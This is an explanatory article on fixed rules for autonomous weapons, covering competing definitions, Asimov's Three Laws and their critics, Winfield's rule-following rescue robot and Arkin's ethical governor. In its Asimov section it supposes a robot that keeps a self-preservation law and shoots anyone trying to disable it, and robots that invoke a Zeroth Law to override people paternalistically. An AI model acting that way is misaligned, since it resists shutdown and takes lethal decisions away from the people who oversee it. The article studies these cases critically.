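# Fixed rules as constraints on robots and autonomous weapons that use force

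## What are fixed rules for a machine that uses force?

Fixed rules for an armed machine are a finite list that people settle before the machine acts and that the machine may not change by itself. Isaac Asimov used the idea in fiction in the 1940s with his Three Laws of Robotics, and engineers and lawyers have since looked for a more serious version in the laws of war. Such a list is attractive because people could read the rules in advance, argue about them and test the machine against them, and after a wrongful killing they could check which rule the machine had followed. It is less clear whether the list can keep a machine within ethical limits, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a machine and what counts as a rule.

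### The machines

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Somebody still switches it on, and somebody has described in advance what counts as a target. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the weapon attacks on the strength of sensor readings and a stored description of its targets, so the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. It need not look like a robot or contain any artificial intelligence. The range is wide:

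- A landmine explodes when something presses on it hard enough, and that one trigger is its whole rule set.
- A ship's air-defence gun, in automatic mode, fires at incoming objects whose speed and course match those of a missile, while the crew watches and can stop it.
- A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target; on some models an operator approves the final dive, on others the software starts it.
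- An armed police robot has so far usually been a remote-controlled vehicle carrying a weapon or an explosive charge, so an officer makes the decision, and it would become autonomous only if software took that decision over.

"Robot" is a narrower term than "autonomous weapon". *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. This definition excludes landmines.

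### Why the definition is in dispute

The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use much the same definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe that this standard definition covers weapons that have existed for decades, including missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and landmines. They think it is too broad for most purposes because, read literally, it also covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda, and arguably a human soldier. They keep a corrected version as a base, to which users add whatever detail their purpose needs.

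Other definitions require much more. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since softened the wording. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a weapon properly beforehand, so no state could lawfully field it, and the definition therefore settles the legal question in advance. The objection seems right about weapons that rewrite their own rules, but Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional. It is weaker against the rest of their definition,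 since almost any computer changes its internal states as it runs.

The dispute matters because a regulation applies only to what its definition covers. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a characterization of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the human operating them. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding but a possible opening to treaty talks. The main clause of an earlier draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), did not contain the words about loss of life. Critics of the word "lethal" had argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon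 rather than a characteristic of it, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* explains. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft of the definition workable and warned states against narrowing it. After the experts adopted the final text by consensus, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had weakened it in the last hours.

The agreed wording is still broad. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that whether the wording covers a system depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood point out that an interceptor built only to hit objects can also kill people, because debris falls on inhabited areas.

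The chair's second clarification distinguished between two ways soldiers can specify targets before an attack. They can pick a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation, or they can describe a class of targets and leave the system to determine which objects in that class to attack. In the second case the system still counts as autonomous, so writing the rules in advance does not turn an autonomous weapon into one under direct human control.

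### Constraints, goals, rules and standards

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy artillery in a valley. Destroying the artillery is the drone's goal. "Do not fire within 500 metres of the hospital" is a constraint, a rule that forbids some actions. Let *A* be the set of available actions and *U(a)* a score for how well action *a* serves the mission. A machine with only a goal picks the action in *A* with the highest *U(a)*. A machine that also has a constraint first removes the forbidden actions from *A* and then picks the best of those left, so a high score cannot make a forbidden strike permissible.

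In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethics into software, Nallur (2020) says the chief advantage of constraints is that a machine that satisfies one is mathematically certain never to reach the state the constraint excludes. This certainty covers only the state as the machine represents it, so a machine whose map shows a hospital in the wrong place can satisfy the constraint and still shell the hospital. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a component that checks each lethal action against coded rules, uses constraints of this kind.

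An engineer can also code a prohibition as a heavy penalty inside *U(a)*, but then it is no longer a strict constraint, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Nallur describes a small humanoid robot that used such penalties, with the largest for harm to people, and notes that a typing error in the code could have reversed the robot's priorities.

Prohibitions are also convenient because a weapon can normally satisfy all of them at once by holding fire. But a duty to act, such as an order to protect a convoy, may conflict with a ban on firing near houses, and then the rules also need to be ranked.

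Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50, specifies in advance which facts decide a case. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", requires someone to judge each case. A rule is quicker to apply and easier to check, but its author has to guess what future cases will look like, so it will forbid some harmless acts and permit some terrible ones. For example, a rule that permits firing into a zone that was empty on Monday would still permit it if a school bus were there on Tuesday. A standard can take the bus into account, provided that someone competent is there to apply it.

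This difference affects how a machine can be programmed. A programmer can code "Do not fire outside this zone" more or less as it stands, but "Do not cause excessive harm" requires a judgement about what is excessive. Either a person converts it beforehand into something computable, such as a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, or the machine makes the judgement itself, as a system built on a language model might. If a person converts it, the standard becomes a rule and has a rule's weaknesses. If the machine makes the judgement, the wording is fixed but the way it is applied can vary.

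A list of rules is fixed if the machine may not change it, though the people in charge may revise it between missions. Each rule has a condition that must hold for it to apply. Even when the list is fixed, the software that detects the condition may have learned to do so from thousands of images instead of following hand-written instructions. The rule "Attack only tanks" can stay the same for twenty years while engineers retrain the tank-recognition software every month, and each retraining changes what the weapon will fire at.

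### Where the rules come from

Such a list can draw on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Four of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires a force to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on a strike to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the strike if the target turns out to be unlawful. The fourth rule forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

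Some of these demands resemble rules, and others are standards. The protection of people hors de combat is close to a rule, although its condition can be hard to observe. Distinction is less like a rule than it first appears, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so its condition depends on conduct as well as status. Proportionality is entirely a standard, since neither "excessive" nor "military advantage" has a unit of measurement. "Feasible", in the duty of precautions, is also a standard.

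The list may also differ from one army to the next, so two allies with identical drones might need different rule files. In the same United Nations transcript, Turkey told the Geneva meeting that the word "must" in the agreed text binds each state only as far as its own obligations go. It added that it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that spells out much of this law.

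Rules of engagement are a second source. These are a military command's orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They can forbid what the law allows, such as strikes on certain bridges, but they cannot allow what the law forbids. Many of these orders name a place, a weapon or a type of target, so they seem easiest to code. Lin and colleagues agree that existing codes make programming easier, but only "in theory". They write that officers know that incomplete rules of engagement cannot assure proper behaviour, and that nobody can anticipate every situation in a complex setting, which leaves many choices to the soldier's best judgement.

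Police work under a stricter test than soldiers. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant who poses no threat at that moment. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and an officer may use lethal force only where it is strictly necessary to protect life against an imminent threat and nothing less will do. A machine held to this test must therefore assess what a person is about to do and whether a milder response would work, rather than who the person is. The Geneva text offers little help here because, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone.

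### Rules written in and behaviour learned

There are two broad ways to build ethics into a machine, which Lin and colleagues call top-down and bottom-up. In a top-down design, engineers start from a stated ethical theory or code, work out what a computer would need to apply it, and build the software accordingly. In a bottom-up design, they create an environment in which the machine tries different courses of action and receives rewards for good ones, roughly as a child develops a sense of morality through experience. Fixed rules are the plainest example of the top-down approach.

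Lin and colleagues thought that, in the near term, it would be enough to program a robot with the basic rules relevant to its job if it does few things, such as patrolling a border or fighting in a carefully bounded area. Such a robot has what they call operational morality, meaning that its designers have foreseen the situations and chosen the responses, and the machine makes no moral judgements of its own. They expected that robots would need functional morality, a capacity of their own to assess moral considerations, as they gain autonomy, meet conditions their designers never imagined and grow too complex for engineers to predict. They also report a broader objection, which they find plausible, that no finite set of rules can guarantee ethical behaviour where the range of possible actions is very large.

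Nallur notes that learning spares designers from committing to one ethical theory, but they must still define the reward in terms of things the machine can observe. If its sensors cannot detect that a man is surrendering, rewards cannot teach it to respect surrender. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning in the field almost certainly cannot undergo the testing and verification that states are legally required to carry out before deploying it. Engineers can avoid this problem by stopping the system from learning once training ends. Its behaviour is then as fixed as a rule-based weapon's, but it does not contain a list of rules that a lawyer could read.

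The two approaches can also be combined. One early medical program in Nallur's survey derived general rules from training cases, aiming for rules that trained ethicists would accept, and then used them to advise nurses, who were free to ignore the advice. Hardly anyone would object to a learned rule when a person can reject its advice, but that is no longer possible once a weapon has fired.

### Three tests for a rule

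A proposed rule for an armed machine can fail in three different places.

A fixed rule must be one that people can state precisely. "Do not fire outside these coordinates" easily meets this requirement. The ban on excessive harm meets it only if somebody specifies how to value lives, how to value military advantage, and at what point one outweighs the other.

A machine can follow a fixed rule only if it can tell when the rule applies. Lin and colleagues suggest that this may be the biggest challenge for designers of rule-based robots, because the system must recognise the situation and have the information that the rule calls for. Even to follow a clearly worded rule such as "Do not attack a person who has surrendered", a machine may have to determine whether a warm shape on a thermal camera at night has raised its arms or is about to throw something.

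A machine can follow its rule exactly and still kill someone it shouldn't. A landmine has a precise rule and a trigger that detects the condition very reliably, yet it can kill a farmer ten years after the war. Whether a machine's behavior is acceptable depends largely on the standard used to judge it. Lin and colleagues require a machine to behave better than human soldiers do, above all by committing fewer war crimes, but they don't require it to be infallible. Someone who believes that no machine should decide to kill a person will reject that standard, however well the machine meets it.

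## Why can Asimov's Three Laws not govern an armed robot?

Isaac Asimov published the Three Laws of Robotics in 1942, in a short story called "Runaround". In his fiction, manufacturers build the laws into the brain of every robot, so that no robot can knowingly break them. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey orders from human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
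3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws come in strict order of priority. A robot must refuse an order to hit someone, and it must walk into a furnace if ordered to, provided that nobody comes to harm as a result. In 1985 Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which takes priority over the other three and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by doing nothing, to let humanity come to harm.

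The laws are fiction, but engineers have read them with interest. According to Clarke (1993), Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to Asimov's stories. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke's two-part study, treats the stories as thought experiments in design.

### What the ranking settles

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury need selenium to keep their life support working, and one of them casually tells a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Something near the pool could destroy the robot. Speedy neither fetches the selenium nor returns, and the men find it running in a huge circle around the pool.

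If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would go to the pool and probably perish there, because obedience outranks self-preservation. It circles instead because the laws in its brain act as forces of varying strength. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, and the casual wording of the order gave the Second Law little force. Let *O* be the constant pull of the order and *D(r)* the push of the danger at distance *r* from the pool. The robot approaches when it is far away, where *O* is larger, and retreats when it is close, where *D(r)* is larger. It therefore circles at the distance where *D(r)* = *O*. When the men put a dangerous chemical in its path, Speedy only shifts to a new line of balance. Finally one of them walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law, which is much stronger than either force, makes the robot stop circling and save him.

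A designer can avoid Speedy's problem by making the ranking strict, so that *O* takes priority however large *D(r)* becomes. But a careless request can then destroy a valuable machine, which is presumably what Speedy's makers wanted to prevent. A strict ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts within a single law, such as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one of them, or when two people give it opposite orders. Clarke notes that the robots in Asimov's later novels break such ties by picking an option at random and sticking to it.

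### The laws on a weapon

Asimov's Three Laws cause problems for an armed robot even when its options aren't tied. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, the military analyst Singer (2009) argues that armies want the opposite of what each law requires. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, but armies put Hellfire missiles on drones in order to injure people.

One reply is that weapons sometimes save lives. A 2017 article in The Conversation considers a drone that kills attackers to protect its own side's citizens, and concludes that it both follows and breaks the First Law. Asimov's later robots resolve such cases by counting lives, so they may harm one person to save several. That would not suit an army either, because enemy soldiers are human too, and a robot that only counted lives might have to kill one of its own side's soldiers to save twenty of the enemy's. Clarke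 adds that the First Law gives a robot no means of telling a good person from a bad one, so it might have to restrain the victim of an assault to protect the attacker.

The First Law is also far stricter than the laws of war. People who believe no machine should ever kill may see this strictness as a virtue, but they want a ban on armed robots rather than a rule for governing them.

The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings in general. Singer asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to give his robot orders, and Clarke describes how someone could defeat a robot guard by ordering it to wait. An engineer can meet this objection fairly easily by writing "obey the officers on this list" instead. The robot then has to check who is speaking, which is a real problem, but armies already have it with human sentries.

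The Third Law tells a robot to protect itself, but armies buy robots partly because they are expendable. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that American robots had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2007. Singer thinks a survival instinct would defeat the purpose of such machines. But he seems to overlook that orders outrank self-protection under the Three Laws, so a robot must approach a bomb if someone orders it to. The Third Law becomes dangerous if an army deletes the First Law, which forbids injuring people, and keeps the other two. The robot then has a reason to shoot anyone who tries to disable it, unless an order forbids this.

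The Zeroth Law would allow an armed robot to fire on very broad grounds, if it judged that killing someone would protect humanity. One of Asimov's characters objects that nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it, as they can with a single person. The robots in the novels adopt the law because they judge themselves best able to apply it, and Clarke thinks it makes them paternalistic. A commander could hardly predict when such a weapon would fire, or at whom.

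### "Human being" and "harm"

An army could keep the First Law and still get around it by narrowing what its robots recognise as a human being. Singer recalls a story in which robots count only one group of people as human, and so carry out genocide without breaking any of the laws. Clarke suggests that a designer could define human beings by skin colour, height or accent. This is fairly plausible, since any weapon has to detect people by features that its sensors can measure, and whoever chooses those features decides whom the rule protects.

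"Harm" is just as open to interpretation. In an early story, a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm and therefore tells people whatever they want to hear. In another, a man has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serve it. The drinker dies of poison, although neither robot knowingly did anything wrong. Clarke describes a character who angrily accuses roboticists of leaving the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law. Military operations often divide work in the same way. If one aircraft reports a position and another bombs it, both can satisfy a rule against knowingly attacking civilians as long as neither has enough information to know that civilians are there.

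Singer also quotes two roboticists who thought nobody could program the laws. One of them, Daniel Wilson, complained that they are in English. That objection is much weaker now, because people can give language models rules in English, and researchers have tried the Three Laws as a prompt. But the laws don't define "harm", so a model still has to determine what counts as harm.

### The duty to prevent harm

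A robot can obey the first half of the First Law, which forbids injuring humans, by doing nothing. Under the second half, doing nothing breaks the law if someone comes to harm whom the robot could have saved. The robot therefore has to predict what will happen to the people around it after each action it could take, and the law sets no limit on how many people it must consider or how far ahead it must look. An armed robot sentry would have to predict whether a man it lets through the gate today will kill somebody next week.

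Clarke points out that the robot must also decide when to stop predicting. It may miss a better option if it acts at once, but the person may die while it gathers more data. It must weigh a likely bruise for one person against an unlikely death for another, and Asimov's stories are inconsistent about how. Even when the robot predicts well, it can behave badly. The Conversation's article gives the example of a care robot whose elderly owner wants to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall. Most people would say that the robot should let her go, but the First Law requires it to interfere.

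Deleting the clause about inaction also creates a loophole. In one of the stories, officials delete it because their robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation. A robot with only the first half of the law could drop a heavy weight towards a person, because it is fast enough to catch the weight, and could then let it fall. A missile that its launcher can still divert in flight raises the same problem. For a weapon, though, the loophole looks fairly easy to close, because the rule can forbid the launch itself.

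### Can a longer list repair them?

Clarke tries to repair the laws by writing down what the stories take for granted. Under his extended list, a robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions, must perform the duties for which it was programmed, and may not help build a robot free of the laws. He also argues that robots would need rules about obeying and protecting the robots that supervise them. Each addition brings new terms to interpret and new possible conflicts, and he says that even the full list would not always ensure appropriate behaviour. He concludes that it is "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules.

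That conclusion is stronger than his evidence. The stories show that three very broad laws fail for robots that do almost anything a person can do, and Asimov chose the situations to make the laws fail. A rule such as "do not fire outside these coordinates" doesn't depend on the meaning of "harm" or "humanity". Clarke distinguishes structured decisions, which follow a known procedure on well-defined data, from unstructured ones, and he considers most structured decisions candidates for automation, subject to cost and risk. His argument is strongest against the hope that a short list of rules can cover unstructured decisions, which include many decisions to use force.

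The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, raises a moral objection that would remain even if the laws worked perfectly. She discusses Andrew, a robot in the story "The Bicentennial Man", whom bullies order to undress and then to take himself apart. Andrew has to obey because the laws rank orders above self-preservation, and he cannot defend himself without risking injury to the bullies. Anderson argues that if a robot like Andrew has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, then laws that make it a slave are immoral. If it has no moral standing, she still finds the laws unsatisfactory, because she expects people who may abuse a humanlike robot to become hard towards other people, as Immanuel Kant thought people who are cruel to animals do.

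Anderson acknowledges that the Kantian half of the argument is stronger the more the machine resembles a human being. It has little force for a gun turret or a drone, and nobody thinks a present-day missile has moral standing. Her preferred alternative, W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, is more relevant to weapons. Each duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. The duties have no fixed order, so they avoid the rigidity of Asimov's list but provide no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority. Anderson suggests that a machine might learn such a procedure from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. A weapon built this way would lose much of the appeal of a fixed list, because people could no longer read the order of priority in advance.

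### In defence of the laws

A defender of Asimov can say that he never offered laws that always work, which is what most of these critics attack. He needed plots, and he was relieved to find that his laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply them. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) propose replacement laws, but they too read the stories as showing that nobody can ensure timely, correct action in every situation.

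The laws also show why ranking constraints is useful, since people can find out beforehand which rule will give way when two conflict. An army might rank "never fire into this zone" above "obey your commander", and that above "bring the vehicle home". This list follows the same order as Asimov's, but its terms are narrower. Under it, no commander can order a strike on the zone, and no robot will fire into the zone to save itself.

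### A robot with a version of the First Law

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a similar ranking into a small wheeled robot. They imagined a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each action it could take next and scores the danger of the result from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for itself and once for the person.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
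|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person, which in this case means bumping into her. The rule ranks the First Law above the Third and leaves out the Second, which requires obedience. It also merges the two halves of the First Law, since the robot may hurt someone slightly to prevent worse harm to her.

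The team used an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A was programmed to follow the rule, and Robot H stood in for the person. H could not detect the hole, so it drove straight on, swerving only for obstacles. Every half-second, A's software simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead. The researchers had therefore limited how much the robot had to predict, while Asimov's law sets no such limit.

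When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. With H in the arena, A left its path each time, drove close enough to make H swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its own goal. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014).

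In those 14 runs, A had enough time to save one of the other two robots. Winfield explains that it "dithers". It set off towards one robot, detected the danger to the other almost immediately, turned, and lost the time it needed. He later conceded that it was too anthropomorphic to say the robot changed its mind, and the mechanism is simple. The two dangers were almost equal, so the software favoured neither rescue. It also kept no memory from one half-second update to the next. This helped A correct errors in its predictions, but presumably also made it easy for A to abandon a rescue it had begun. The successful runs depended largely on chance, when small differences in position or timing made A detect one danger first.

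Asimov's own remedy, to choose at random and stick to the choice, might well have prevented most of the failures. The robot must stick to its choice because one that chose again every half-second would keep dithering. The team deliberately added no such rule because they thought ethicists, rather than engineers, should decide whom a robot saves. That is reasonable if the two people differ in some morally relevant way, but if they don't, it is hard to see who would prefer a robot that saves neither.

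The experiment is good evidence that engineers can build a ranked rule and that a tie can make it fail. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given robots even limited moral principles. But the team had avoided the hardest parts of the First Law. They told A where the hole was, an external tracking system supplied everyone's position, and "harm" meant entering a marked square. Winfield does not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

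Writing on Robohub, a robotics news site, Winfield classes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. But a narrow prohibition, such as a no-fire zone, looks easier to build than a system that judges results. For an armed robot, judging by results is also riskier. Under the published rule, the robot chooses the least unsafe outcome for a person. If the robot had a gun and there were two people in the arena, the action with the lowest total danger might be to shoot one of them.

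## How would the laws of war be built into a robot?

The best-known design puts prohibitions ahead of any calculation of harm. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed it to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a working prototype of its central part, the ethical governor. Arkin's team is generally credited with the first program that reasons explicitly about ethical concepts, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of such software.

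### From a proposed attack to a shot

The name comes from James Watt's steam-engine governor, which keeps an engine's speed within set limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It receives each lethal action the robot is about to take and allows, changes or blocks it, but doesn't look for targets or plan attacks.

The governor considers an attack only if a commander has authorised the robot to use lethal force, a military need for it exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

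1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It does this afresh for every proposed action.
3. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Commanders set the threshold before the mission.
4. It compares the statements with every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
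5. It looks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
6. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with less harm to everything else, and compares the remaining harm with a limit.
7. If the harm is within the limit, the robot fires, perhaps with a different weapon or from a different place than the controller had proposed. If not, the governor blocks the attack and reports why, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan.

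Under the algorithm, the robot also treats a target who has surrendered or is wounded as a non-combatant and asks friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

The logic in steps 4 and 5 is short. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₘ be the conditions of the prohibitions and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the conditions of the obligations. The governor goes on to step 6 only if

(not *f*₁ and not *f*₂ and … and not *f*ₘ) and (*o*₁ or *o*₂ or … or *o*ₙ).

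The robot can fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The obligation is the more unusual requirement, because the laws of war generally permit a soldier to attack an enemy combatant without a specific order to attack that one. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that a machine should fire only where the rules of engagement require it to. A robot with no obligations therefore never fires. But if an obligation holds and nothing in the later steps stops the attack, the robot fires, whereas a human soldier can let go an enemy he could lawfully shoot. Commanders can reduce this problem by writing the obligations narrowly.

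### One rule in code

The governor stores each rule as a record with several fields. This one, from the prototype, protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
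| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions let an operator find out why the governor blocked an attack. The software tests the logical form, which is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a landmark.

The logical form is stricter than the description. The description forbids attacks on a museum, but the logical form forbids attacks on anything near one, so a robot couldn't fire at an enemy tank parked beside the museum, even with a missile that would leave the building intact. That seems a sensible way to err, but a programmer had to decide what counts as near without guidance from the description.

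Missing information is a bigger worry. If the map leaves out a mosque, presumably no statement about a landmark appears, so the condition is false and the prohibition doesn't stop the robot from firing. Missing evidence for an obligation has the opposite effect, because a robot that lacks evidence that it has found a convoy has no reason to fire.

The governor keeps rules from the laws of war in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. It keeps each mission's rules of engagement in a short-term store. A commander can therefore change the kill zones between flights without changing the rules that protect hospitals.

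### How the governor limits harm

In step 6 the governor starts with the most effective weapon for the target. It checks every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards those that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the least carnage and looks up whether the damage is acceptable. If it isn't, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

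The limit depends on the target's military necessity, a priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high) that people assign in advance:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
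| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team calls these values purely hypothetical, but they show what an army would have to supply. Levels 3 and 4 have identical values, and level 5 has no upper limit. People disagree about whether any table can replace the legal judgement on proportionality, but this software can't finish step 6 without a table.

### The cemetery and the convoy

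The team tested the governor in a simulator. A drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew a set path over two kill zones, the only areas where its orders allowed an attack. They programmed its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

In one kill zone, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor establishes that the target is a group of soldiers, that the drone has identified it, and that it is inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, since a cemetery counts as one. The landmark prohibition applies, so the governor blocks the attack at step 4 without evaluating obligations or harm.

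The rule protects the cemetery rather than the mourners, although the outcome looks humane. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, the rule would not have applied, and the safety of any civilians at the graveside would have depended on the harm calculation.

In the other zone the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded block of flats to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies. The governor then searches for a position from which to release the GBU-12. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the flats, where the harm would be too great for a target of this priority. It finds a position that spares both buildings, so it allows the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

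The hospital and the flats both survive. The prohibition protects the hospital whatever the target is worth, but only the table protects the flats, which would lose that protection at a necessity of 5 even though they are full of people.

When the team introduces the mission, it sets the necessity of attacking this convoy at 2 and calls it "relatively low", but when it explains the attack, it calls it "moderate". The attack passes under either description if a few deaths in a taxi count as low damage. The table gives no number of deaths for "low", so somebody has to decide that too.

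The choice of weapon is harder to defend. In the team's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and may kill civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and may kill civilians within 20 feet. A Hellfire would therefore probably have spared the taxi, but the published algorithm tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one that passes. It looks for the least harmful position from which to drop that weapon, but it never compares weapons. A commander who saw both options might still prefer the bomb, since the missile would usually fail, but he would know that he had a choice. The legal duty of precautions also covers the choice of weapon. An engineer could fix this quite easily by having the software compare all the weapons before it picks one.

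### What the demonstration takes for granted

The two runs show that software can apply coded prohibitions to a proposed attack, block or move it, and report the reason. But Arkin's team calls accurate target identification a major assumption of its research, and neither scenario includes a misidentified target or a hospital missing from the map. Park likewise notes in *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book on the project, that Arkin starts from the hypothetical that all the other necessary technology exists.

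Engineers often test one component on correct inputs before they connect the rest, so this limits what the runs prove but isn't a flaw in the method. The design also forbids the robot to attack a target below the certainty threshold, though the robot may manoeuvre for a better look. This rule doesn't help when the robot is highly certain but wrong.

Lawyers have also objected to the legal side of the project. In comments printed with Park's synopsis, Philip Alston doubts that anyone can reduce the laws of war to programmable formulae, and Sarah Knuckey points to a decade of heated argument among lawyers about the meaning of distinction and of direct participation in hostilities. If lawyers disagree, it is unclear which reading the programmer should code. Arkin could answer that an army may choose the most cautious reading, as the landmark rule does, and give up some lawful attacks. This works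 reasonably well for "near a museum" but less well for "excessive", because the most cautious reading there might be to permit no civilian deaths at all, and few armies would accept a robot with that rule.

### The rest of Arkin's design

The governor is one of four components, and it inspects an action only after the robot has chosen it. Another component, ethical behavioural control, applies the same constraints while the robot is choosing, so that it chooses only among permissible actions. When both are used, the governor acts as a second check.

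The ethical adaptor reviews what the robot has done and changes its constraints in response. Arkin modelled it on guilt, but only in the sense that a bad outcome changes later behaviour, and the robot needn't feel anything. The adaptor doesn't fully fit the idea of a fixed list, since it lets the machine revise its own rules. Arkin and colleagues therefore forbid changes during a mission, so the rules stay fixed while the weapon is in use but can change between missions. They also require the system to explain each change to the operator before the next mission, and they exclude from the ethical components any machine learning that people can't inspect.

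Before a mission, the responsibility advisor has the operator confirm that he has had training in the prohibitions, read an explanation of every obligation to fire, and tick a box to accept each one. It also shows him similar past missions with ethicists' verdicts on them, then prompts him for a final authorisation. Arkin and colleagues want to be able to trace any war crime back to a person, and they extend responsibility to those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code. Ticking boxes may become a formality, as it has for most people who install software, but it does create a record of who accepted which obligations.

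The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can stop any attack with what Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button". The operator can also insist on an attack that the governor has blocked. The advisor then explains the refusal, two people have to sign, and military lawyers receive a message for later review. Arkin and colleagues would let only humans override the governor's refusal, and would permit an override that violates the laws of war only in the face of an imminent catastrophe.

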